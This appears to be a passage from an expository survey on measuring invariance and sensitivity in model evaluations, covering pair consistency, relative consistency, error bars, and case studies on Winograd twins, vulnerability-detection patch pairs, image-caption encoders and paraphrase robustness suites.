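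No rule for combining the rates can make up for a poor choice of edits. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) shows this on a task where an exact algorithm supplies the correct labels. Given a network of points joined by weighted edges, the model must find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the points. Attaching a new piece of network by a single edge never changes which of the original edges belong to the tree, but attaching it by two edges can, because the new piece may offer a lower-weight route. Dong and Qin kept only the two-edge attachments that did change an original label. They also made label-changing edits by lowering the weight of one original edge, without attaching anything.

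In one study, researchers trained a transformer to ignore single-edge attachments. Their joint rate is the share of networks, among those the model solved perfectly before any edit, on which it both ignored the single-edge attachment and answered correctly after the cost edit. Training raised this rate from 97.0% to as much as 98.9%. But the share of two-edge attachments to which the model responded at all fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%, depending on the training method. The model had become less responsive to attached material, including material that mattered. The joint rate did not reflect this because the cost edit attached nothing. A joint score should therefore include label-changing edits that resemble the label-preserving ones.

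### Ratios computed inside the model

When a model outputs a score instead of a label, invariance and sensitivity can be measured in units that are hard to combine. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports them separately. Its invariance error is the average change in an image's similarity to its caption after the caption is paraphrased. For sensitivity, it reports the average fall in similarity after an edit that makes the caption wrong, and the share of such edits that lower similarity, which is about 50% by chance. A model that gives every caption the same score has a perfect invariance error of 0 and scores 0 on both sensitivity measures. Dividing all of a model's scores by ten would also cut its invariance error to a tenth, without improving its rankings.

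A ratio avoids this problem because rescaling affects the top and bottom equally. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, use a ratio to study the hidden states of language models, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for a text. For each anchor sentence they collected paraphrases and versions with a different meaning, and recorded how far each one moved the hidden state. They then measured the part of the movement that lies along a set of learned directions, and squared its length to get an "energy". Their ratio is

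S/T = average of (energy of a meaning change ÷ mean energy of the paraphrases of the same anchor)

If two meaning changes have energies of 3 and 5 and the paraphrases average 2, the ratio is (1.5 + 2.5)/2 = 2. Across seven language models, the ratio ranged from 1.05 to 2.05 for a shared set of learned directions and from 0.57 to 0.86 for random directions. The low ratios for random directions suggest that changes of wording usually moved the hidden state more than changes of meaning did.

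The formula for this ratio includes neither the model's answer nor the correct one, so it doesn't score predictions. If someone added a final layer that outputs "positive" for every hidden state, the classifier would always give the same answer, but the ratio would stay the same. A ratio of 2 also doesn't show whether either movement is large enough to change an answer. Ahtesham and Zhong do show that their directions affect the output. Removing the learned components of a meaning change from the hidden state shrank the gap between the model's next-word probabilities and those for the anchor by a median of 7% to 29%, depending on the model. Removing unrelated components had almost no effect. But their target was the model's own output for the anchor, which may be wrong.

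### Why larger bundles give lower scores

If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its answers are independent, it answers all k questions in a bundle correctly with probability p^k.

| Accuracy per answer | 2 answers | 3 answers | 4 answers | 6 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 53% |
| 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% | 12% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 1.6% |

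A fall from 90% accuracy to 66% consistency on bundles of four is therefore not evidence of a shortcut. The informative comparison is between actual consistency and p^k, the consistency expected if the answers were independent. On CondaQA's bundles of four, the strongest model was 73.3% accurate, so its expected consistency was 29%, but its actual consistency was 42.2%. The constant predictor was 47.8% accurate, so its expected consistency was 5%, but its actual consistency was 1.4%.

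Consistency scores from different datasets are hard to compare for the same reason. Gardner and colleagues report a consistency of 59.0% on BoolQ, whose sets have almost six members on average, and 30.1% on NLVR2, whose sets have about three. If every BoolQ set had the average size and the answers were independent, the model would have answered every question correctly in about 17% of the sets. Its errors must have been concentrated, with about 98 wrong answers to edited questions falling in roughly 29 of the 70 sets.

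The same compounding occurs within a single input if the model has to give many answers about it. Dong and Qin count a violation when any original edge changes its label after a label-preserving attachment. Without invariance training, violations occurred on 2.9% of networks with 16 points and 76.2% of those with 64. Larger networks have more edges whose labels can change, so Dong and Qin also report the rate per edge, which rose only 5.5-fold in a closely related set of models.

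Chance levels also depend on the form of the test. Zhu and colleagues extend their formulas to groups of m images and k captions, where k is larger than m. If each image must score highest with its own caption, random scores pass with probability 1/k^m. If only the correct overall assignment of captions to images must score highest, the probability is (k − m)!/k!. For two images and three captions, these probabilities are 1/9 and 1/6.

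| Test | Requirement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, two labels | Both answers right | 25% |
| Triple, two labels | All three answers right | 12.5% |
| Two images and two yes-or-no questions | All four answers right | 6.3% |
| One image, two right captions, one wrong | Both right captions outscore the wrong one | 33.3% |
| Two images, two captions (Winoground) | All four comparisons right | 16.7% |
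| Two images, three captions | Each image prefers its own caption | 11.1% |

Random guessing is not the only baseline worth reporting. On label-preserving pairs with balanced labels, a constant predictor's 50% is twice the chance level.

### Relative consistency

Johnson and Marasović developed a measure called relative consistency that takes accuracy into account. It is the probability that a model with the same number of right answers, distributed at random over the test, would get both items right in no more pairs than the actual model did. A low value means that the model gets both items right in fewer pairs than chance would produce at its accuracy.

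Suppose a test has n pairs and the model gives r right answers out of 2n. A completed pair needs two right answers, so the model completes at most r/2 pairs, rounded down. Each of the 2n − r wrong answers rules out at most one pair, so the model completes at least r − n pairs, or zero if that is negative. With 100 pairs and 130 right answers, it completes between 30 and 65 pairs.

Most values in this range are very unlikely. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The number of ways to complete exactly c pairs with r right answers is

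m(c, r) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, r − 2c) × 2^(r − 2c)

C(n, c) counts the ways to choose the completed pairs. The other r − 2c right answers must all go to different pairs, and C(n − c, r − 2c) counts the ways to choose those pairs. Either member of each of those pairs can be the one answered correctly, which gives the factor 2^(r − 2c). Relative consistency is the sum of m(i, r) over every possible i ≤ c, divided by C(2n, r), the number of ways to place r right answers anywhere.

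With three pairs and four right answers, there are C(6, 4) = 15 possible arrangements, of which twelve complete one pair and three complete two. A model that completes two pairs has a relative consistency of 100%, and a model that completes one has 80%, even though one is the fewest possible. The measure counts ties in the model's favour, so it is too generous on very small tests.

Johnson and Marasović compare two imaginary models on 100 pairs. One has 65% accuracy and 45% consistency, and the other has 75% accuracy and 55% consistency. If right answers were scattered at random, the first model would get both answers right in about 42 pairs and the second in about 56. The less accurate model is therefore more consistent than its accuracy predicts, with a relative consistency of 93.0%, and the more accurate one is slightly less consistent than predicted, at 37.1%. Johnson and Marasović still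 recommend the more accurate model to someone choosing one to use. Relative consistency is meant for comparing training methods, to find which ones encourage consistency beyond what accuracy alone brings.

This explains how two models with almost the same consistency can have very different relative consistencies.

| | Pairs | Accuracy | Possible consistency | Expected at random | Actual | Relative consistency |
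|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 150 | 55.3% | 10.7% to 55.3% | 30.5% | 17.3% | About 0% |
| ROPES | 974 | 40.1% | 0% to 40.1% | 16.1% | 17.6% | 97.8% |

If the parser's right answers had been distributed among the pairs by chance, it would have completed about 46 pairs. It completed only 26 because its right answers tended to fall in different pairs. The ROPES model had fewer right answers but completed slightly more pairs than expected by chance.

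The ROPES result is less impressive than 97.8% suggests, because the model beat the random expectation by only 1.5 points. Lenient scoring could account for that whole difference, since Gardner and colleagues required an exact match for accuracy on ROPES but accepted any answer with an F1 score above 0.8 for consistency.

### What relative consistency assumes

The counting formula treats every arrangement of right answers as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that all questions are equally difficult. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that this is false in practice. Suppose a model answers each question independently, with 95% accuracy on half of the pairs and 35% on the other half. Its overall accuracy is 65%, and it should answer both questions correctly in (0.95² + 0.35²)/2, or 51%, of the pairs. The formula gives 42%. On 100 pairs, the model's relative consistency would typically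 be close to 100% simply because some pairs are easier than others.

Differences in difficulty within pairs have the opposite effect, though usually a smaller one. If the edited versions are harder than the anchors, a model that answers the two independently gets both right in a share of pairs equal to the product of the two accuracies, which is lower than the square of their average. For parsing, the product is 29.8%, still far above the actual 17.3%. Shared difficulty can't explain the parser's result either, since it would raise consistency. So I trust a very low relative consistency more than a very high one.

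The kind of edit matters even more. Johnson and Marasović tested a smaller version of UnifiedQA-v2 on each of CondaQA's three kinds of edit.

| Original paired with | Accuracy | Consistency | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 66.3% | 58.2% | 100.0% |
| Scope edit | 66.8% | 42.9% | 17.1% |
| Affirmative edit | 67.1% | 42.4% | 10.1% |

Accuracy is nearly the same in each row. A model that tends to repeat its answer will get both answers right in many paraphrase pairs, but in few pairs where the correct answer changes. In the extreme case, a constant predictor on balanced labels has a relative consistency of 100% on label-preserving pairs and practically zero on label-changing ones. The two kinds of pair therefore still need separate scores, even with relative consistency.

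Scoring whole bundles can hide the problem. With the paper's formulas for larger bundles, the same model had a relative consistency of 99.9% on all four versions together, because its strong result on paraphrases outweighed its weak results on the other edits. Johnson and Marasović recommend pairs in which one member has a feature and the other lacks it.

Relative consistency also depends on the size of the test. If the two imaginary models kept the same accuracy and consistency on 1,000 pairs instead of 100, one model's relative consistency would rise from 93.0% to above 99.9%, and the other's would fall from 37.1% to about 2%. A significance test behaves similarly, detecting smaller differences as the data grows. On the edited version of ROPES that Dua and colleagues used, which has 844 pairs, all three training methods have a relative consistency of 100.0%, although their consistencies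 range from 52.1% to 64.7%. The weakest of the three was 65.7% accurate and could have completed up to 65.7% of the pairs, even though Johnson and Marasović describe a model at 100% as having reached a peak for its accuracy.

The paper also considers, but does not adopt, reporting where a model's consistency lies between the minimum and maximum for its accuracy. The imaginary models are 43% and 20% of the way from the minimum to the maximum, and these figures would be the same on 1,000 pairs. This measure does not show how likely such a result would be by chance, so the two measures complement each other.

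### Sampling error and what to report

A consistency score is a share of bundles, so its sampling error depends on how many bundles there are, however many answers they contain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For a share b of n independent items, it is

standard error = √(b(1 − b)/n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The interval runs from about 11% to 23% for the parser, with 150 pairs, and from about 47% to 71% for BoolQ, with 70 sets.

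The formula is unreliable for small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for fewer than a few hundred items. If a model failed all 70 BoolQ sets, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, which Dong and Qin use, would run from 0% to about 5% for the same result.

Accuracy over the individual answers needs a different correction, because the answers in a bundle are related. Miller uses clustered standard errors, which account for correlations within each group of questions. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. With label-changing pairs, the correction can instead reduce the standard error. The parser tended to get one answer in a pair right and the other wrong, so its accuracy varies less from sample to sample than it would with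 300 independent answers. The clustered standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 without the correction.

A tester can also estimate the error by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the score on many random resamples of the test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters. If several contrast sets come from the same passage, the passage should be the cluster. Even these corrections can fail when there are few clusters, so *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* uses a Bayesian model that allows performance to vary between clusters.

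Comparisons between models that answered the same bundles should be paired by item. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each item and then the standard error of those differences, which is usually smaller than the standard error from treating the two scores as unrelated. If results are simply right or wrong, it is enough to count the items on which the models disagree. In Dong and Qin's test of 1,000 two-edge attachments, the model without invariance training responded on 179 to 354 pairs where the trained model did not, depending on the run. The reverse happened on 6 to 16 pairs, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

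Small differences in relative consistency call for particular caution. On CondaQA's scope edits, Johnson and Marasović found that changing the training objective left consistency at 42.9% but raised relative consistency from 17.1% to 30.4%. They suggest the model may have unlearned a few individual answers without losing any pairs in which it got both answers right. The percentages correspond to 196 pairs, or 392 answers, so the whole increase comes from two fewer right answers.

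The most useful thing to publish is the set of counts behind the scores, separately for label-preserving and label-changing edits. The parser's percentages correspond to these:

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor right | 26 | 71 |
| Anchor wrong | 43 | 10 |

A reader can use these four numbers to calculate both accuracies, the consistency and the relative consistency, along with a confidence interval for each accuracy and for the consistency. If there are more than two labels, the report should also include how often the prediction changed, because a pair with one right answer no longer shows whether it did. For larger bundles, the report should give their sizes and the constant predictor's score. It should also use the same rule for a right answer throughout, which would have avoided the doubt about ROPES.

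## Where joint scoring changed the verdict on a benchmark

A model's pair score, the share of pairs in which it gets both items right, can be lower than its accuracy without changing the verdict on the model. If getting one item right were independent of getting the other right, the pair score would be about the accuracy squared. If the correct answer differs within each pair and the score is far below that square, the model tends to repeat its answer when it should change it. A verdict can also change because the two scores rank models differently, and then we have to work out which score was misleading.

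### Winograd schema twins

In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. The Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a test of common sense from 2012, contains 273 such sentences, and almost all of them come in pairs called twins. Researchers scored each sentence separately, and by 2020 the best models seemed close to solving tests of this kind. RoBERTa-large was 89.7% accurate on WSC after fine-tuning on Winogrande, a much larger crowdsourced collection.

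Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, gave a model credit only if it got both twins right. They also tested models without fine-tuning, to find out how much common sense the models already had. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and hid the word that differs between the twins. For example, the model had to choose between "large" and "small" to complete "the trophy is too ...".

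The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracy and the pair score, using the formulas for pairs with one or neither answer right.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Accuracy squared | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned, WSC | 89.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 20.6% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned, Winogrande | 71.5% | 51.1% | 58.5% | 26.1% | 15.5% |
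| RoBERTa-large, not fine-tuned, WSC | 73.9% | 54.6% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-large, not fine-tuned, Winogrande | 54.9% | 30.1% | 12.5% | 84.7% | 2.8% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, not fine-tuned, Winogrande | 58.7% | 34.4% | 20.8% | 75.7% | 3.5% |

The fine-tuned model's scores are lower mostly because joint scoring is stricter. On WSC, it got both sentences in a pair right about as often as it would if its two answers were independent. In each of the 28 pairs it failed, it chose the same noun for both sentences. This is weak evidence of a fault, because 28 wrong answers placed at random among 136 pairs would all land in different pairs about one time in five.

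On Winogrande, scoring twin sentences as pairs shows that the fine-tuned model does not ignore the word that differs between them. It chose a different noun for each twin in 74% of pairs, more often than it would if its two answers were independent, and both answers were correct in about four in five of those pairs.

A model that gets both twins right may still be using other shortcuts. When Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns from the sentence, leaving something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", the model still got both twins right in 40% of WSC pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. One WSC sentence says that Sam broke his ankles, is walking with crutches, and that soon "they" should be unnecessary. "Unnecessary" is more closely associated with crutches than with ankles, so a model can find the answer by word association. If both twins contain such a clue, a model can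 pass the pair without using common sense.

Joint scoring changed the verdict for the models without fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large was slightly better than chance on single Winogrande sentences, but its pair score was half the chance level. It got exactly one twin right in 85% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random guesser. It usually chose the same word whichever noun came before it, which makes it much closer to a constant predictor, although Elazar and colleagues call such performance random.

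Those over-invariant errors may come from a simple preference for the more common word. When RoBERTa-large did change its word, it was right more than four times as often as it was wrong, so it had some relevant knowledge. Filling in the hidden word is also a different task from resolving a pronoun. All these models are now of historical interest.

### Vulnerable functions and their repairs

In software security, ordinary fixes provide label-changing edits, so researchers don't have to write them for a test. When developers fix a security flaw, the old and new versions of the function form a minimal pair. A detector should flag the old version as vulnerable but not the new one.

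In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested machine-learning detectors for both invariance and sensitivity. Such detectors had reached up to 70% accuracy on single functions. The paper defines label-preserving and label-changing edits much as the joint definition does, using an oracle that determines whether code is vulnerable. The label-preserving edits included renaming variables and inserting statements that never run, and the label-changing edits were the developers' own repairs.

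Label-preserving edits of 11 kinds lowered the scores of six models from the public leaderboard of a popular benchmark. Training on the same kind of edit recovered 69.0% of the loss on one dataset and 66.2% on the other, but training on a different kind lowered scores further. The models had learned to ignore the kinds of edit they were trained on, but not label-preserving edits in general.

To test the models on repairs, Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs, a set of about 26,200 C functions, half vulnerable and half repaired. After ordinary training, none of the six models could tell the two halves apart, and their average accuracy was worse than random guessing. The new verdict was that the detectors made both errors, responding to irrelevant changes in the code and missing the change that removed the flaw. Stricter scoring can't explain why they missed the repairs, because the score was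 still accuracy on single functions.

Wrong labels could explain some of it. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) had three people examine 50 functions labeled vulnerable in VulnPatchPairs. They judged only 36% to be vulnerable. Some of the others had changed only to stay consistent with a fix elsewhere, and in some cases the flaw was spread over several functions. A good detector should give the same answer for such a function before and after the patch.

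As a rough estimate, suppose 36% of the pairs have correct labels and neither version is vulnerable in the rest. A perfect detector would match both labels in each pair of the first group and one in each pair of the second, for an accuracy of 68%. Bad labels could lower a perfect detector's accuracy by about 32 points, but not to chance.

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, using two labelling methods that were 86% and 92% accurate. In their most striking result, StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, had an F1 score of 68.26% on an older dataset called BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags).

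This fall came from differences between the datasets, not from pairing. Only 25% of BigVul's vulnerable labels were correct, and 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in its test data were exact copies of training examples. F1 also depends on how common vulnerable functions are. A detector that flags every function has an F1 of 67% if half of them are vulnerable, but about 6% if 3% are, as in PrimeVul as a whole. The result is a good reason to distrust scores on BigVul, but it doesn't show how a model responds to a repair.

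Ding and colleagues also found that even GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, did no better than random guessing on PrimeVul's separate paired test.

### Recent models on the same kind of pair

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran seven more recent models on five existing sets of pairs and one they assembled themselves. They asked for a verdict on each function three times and took the majority. They also tested 61 open models on 1,000 pairs from their own set.

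GPT-5.2 had the best or joint-best F1 of the seven models on five of the six sets, but it never ranked above fifth by the share of pairs with both answers right. The table gives results for five of the models on the 1,000 pairs, with two hypothetical detectors for comparison.

| Detector | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 61% | 0.67 |
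| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 55% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 58% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 55% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 53% | 0.52 |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |

F1 was misleading. Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.2 have the same F1 as a constant predictor that flags every function, and GPT-5.2's high F1 came largely from flagging almost everything. Across all 42 combinations of model and dataset, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions of a function, and only 0.16 with how often it got both right.

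But the share of pairs with both answers right can mislead too. A coin toss would score 25%, which is higher than 65 of the 68 models scored. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scores higher than Claude Opus 4.8 because it gives the two versions different answers more often. It did so in 32% of pairs and got both right in 65% of those. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 20% of pairs but got both right in 90% of those.

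This also changes how to read GPT-4's older score on PrimeVul's pairs, which Cichoń and Dmitruk quote as 12.9%, about half what coin flips would get. A model can score that low and still recognise some repairs if it usually gives both versions in a pair the same answer but is nearly always right when its answers differ.

Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore recommend a net score, which is the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both wrong. A model that flags functions at random has an expected net score of zero, whatever its flagging rate. For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% confidence interval for the net score included zero.

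The net score is less new than it looks. Let a be accuracy over all the functions and b the share of pairs with both right, as before. The share with neither right is 1 − 2a + b, so

net score = b − (1 − 2a + b) = 2a − 1

On a balanced set of pairs, ordinary accuracy therefore ranks models in the same order as the net score does (apart from the few functions without a clear verdict). Part of the change in the verdict on GPT-5.2 comes from the choice of F1, and using accuracy instead would have corrected that part without pairing.

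The pairs help explain the low accuracy. GPT-5.2 gave both versions the same answer in 87% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 80% and Grok 4.3 in 71%. Of the 68 models, 64 repeated their answer significantly more often than they would have if they had judged the two versions independently. They seem to respond mostly to the code that the versions share, and the repair often doesn't change their answer. The models make these over-invariant errors regardless of which score a tester reports.

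Other details of the test made less difference. Using another language model instead of a fixed rule to extract the verdict from each answer changed the pair score by 0.1 points for the median model. Increasing GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens raised its pair score by 2.2 points on a sample of 90 pairs, which could be due to chance. The exact rankings are much less certain than the overall pattern, because only 3 of the 36 gaps between neighbouring models were statistically clear.

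The function alone may not contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable, since some flaws depend on code elsewhere in the program. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on these pairs, but they trained linear probes on the models' internal activations to score each function. On 564 pairs of nearly equal length, the median probe ranked the vulnerable version higher 78% of the time. The written verdicts of the six models they examined most closely scored 50% to 57% across the full 1,000 pairs.

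The probes may only be detecting differences in code length. The repaired version is longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so a rule that calls the shorter version vulnerable would be right that often. On the 125 pairs where the repair removed code, the median probe was right only 55% of the time. The activations do contain a signal that the written answers don't reflect, but it could be an artifact of how developers fix bugs.

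Newer models may do better, as may systems that do more than read one function. Cichoń and Dmitruk mention a multi-agent system that first works out what the code is supposed to do and gets both answers right on 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs, far more than any single model in their comparison.

### Image captions

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (November 2025) tests both invariance and sensitivity in nine encoders that score how well a caption fits an image. SigLIP models do well on the usual tests of such encoders, which ask them to classify images without further training. The study used 40,000 images with five captions each and edited only the captions. Label-preserving edits rephrased a caption, often just by adding words such as "a photo of". Label-changing edits replaced one object, colour or number with another.

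In the table, lower is better for invariance error, and higher is better for the other columns. The last column gives the share of comparisons that the true caption won when the false one was also rephrased.

| Encoder | Invariance error | Average fall for a false caption | True caption wins | True caption wins, false one rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% | 90.0% |
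| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% | 74.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.008 | 0.046 | 89.8% | 86.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 87.3% | 75.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% | 63.7% |
| SigLIP base, 224 pixels | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| SigLIP base, 384 pixels | 0.058 | −0.021 | 46.4% | 50.5% |

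Invariance and sensitivity rank the encoders differently only within each family. Both measures rank the five CLIP-type encoders above the four SigLIP ones, which gives a rank correlation of about 0.76 between the invariance error and the share of true captions that outscore false ones. Among the CLIP-type encoders, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 is the most sensitive to false captions and the least stable under paraphrase. Its larger invariance error may partly reflect the scale of its scores, which also change more when the caption becomes false.

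SigLIP large picks the true caption only 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. A paraphrase test alone would miss this weakness and make the model look almost as good as the CLIP models, because its invariance error is only slightly worse than theirs.

Rephrasing the false caption changes the models' ranking again. A model then has to give more weight to the wrong word than to the new phrasing. EVA02-CLIP, the encoder least affected by phrasing, ranks first, while the two original CLIP models lose about 12 points each. Of the paper's measures, this one is closest to a joint score.

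The verdict on SigLIP should wait for an independent check. When the edit changed the object, SigLIP base scored the true caption higher in only 47% of comparisons, against 95% for CLIP ViT-B/16. An encoder that can classify images should be able to tell a caption about a dog from one about something else. SigLIP 2 also did worst on the edits that the study rated as the strongest contradictions, scoring the true caption higher only 12% of the time, which is odd if the measurements are sound. On Winoground, though, SigLIP 2-Giant had a higher text score than CLIP.

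The paper suggests that SigLIP's training objective is the cause, since it scores each image-caption pair separately, while CLIP learns to rank captions against each other. This difference might explain a weaker preference for true captions, but it is harder to see why it would produce a slight preference for false ones.

### Two suites that change only the wording

Two test suites from 2026 use only edits that are meant to preserve the correct answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) edits questions from well-known benchmarks by adding typos, extra spaces or irrelevant context, putting quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, or paraphrasing. It tests Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models.

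The edits lowered average performance by as much as 21%. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level edit lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Step-by-step reasoning improved Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy but barely made the model more robust to the edits. Across three word-level edits, its average drop in score shrank from 2.79 points to 2.38.

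Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a given version of a question correctly and 0 otherwise. Then

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The brittleness score is the variance within questions divided by the total variance. Suppose a test has two questions, each in four versions, and a model gets every version of the first question right but only two versions of the second. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 lies between the questions and 0.125 within them, so the brittleness score is two thirds. In the real tests, it was around half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. Because each version was run only once, these figures also include any random variation between runs.

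Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on three benchmarks. A language model reworded the questions by replacing words with synonyms or changing the grammar, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and grammatical changes by 1.6.

If the edits preserve the answer, a model that was right before an edit and wrong after it has made an over-sensitive error. To check that they do, Romanou and colleagues had three experts review samples of the riskiest edits and used a language-model judge, which flagged only 5 of 2,400 as having removed information needed for the answer. But the default settings gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, which can make a question harder to read even when no information is lost.

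The synonyms are more doubtful. Kostić and colleagues give the example of a question about which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". Someone who knows the theory by its name would find the new question harder, even though the answer is technically the same.

The two suites also give different results for rewording. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues replaced words with synonyms. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered its score by an average of only 0.9 points over six benchmarks that included MMLU. The benchmarks differ, but a gap this large suggests that forced synonyms cause problems that ordinary paraphrases do not.

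Some verdicts depend on what counts as a change in ranking. Romanou and colleagues report that a single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but they count even one swap between two close models as a change. Kostić and colleagues describe the MMLU ranking as highly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.98 after the synonym edits. With 23 models, that means about two or three of the 253 pairs changed order, so this ranking also changed by Romanou and colleagues' standard.

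Kostić and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less robust on MMLU, because those models lost more points. But a model that guesses among four options already scores about 25%, so it has no accuracy above chance to lose. The last column of this table therefore shows each loss divided by the number of points by which the model's original accuracy exceeded 25%.

| Model | Original accuracy | Points lost after synonyms | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
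|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 13.3% | −0.3 | Not meaningful |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.7% | 0.9 | Not meaningful |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

The two steadiest models could barely do the task or couldn't do it at all. Among the others, the larger models lost a smaller share of their performance, so larger models appear less robust on MMLU only because of the metric.

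Neither suite can show whether a stable model changes its answer when an edit changes the correct one. A constant predictor has a brittleness score of 0, and only its low accuracy would expose it. A model that has memorised a benchmark and recognises each question under new wording would be both accurate and stable, but it might still give the memorised answer after an edit that makes it wrong.

In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) guard against a similar problem when they study models' internal representations. They require a representation to stay nearly the same under paraphrase and to differ between texts with different meanings. Demir and colleagues use "dependent" prompts for the same purpose in fairness tests.

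With one more edit, the Maslow question could test both invariance and sensitivity. The edited question would ask which approach expresses the idea that the body keeps its internal state in balance, making "Homeostatic regulation" the right option. A model that had only learned to connect Maslow's name with "Hierarchy of needs" would probably get the original and reworded questions right, but it would probably get the edited question wrong if that question still mentioned Maslow.
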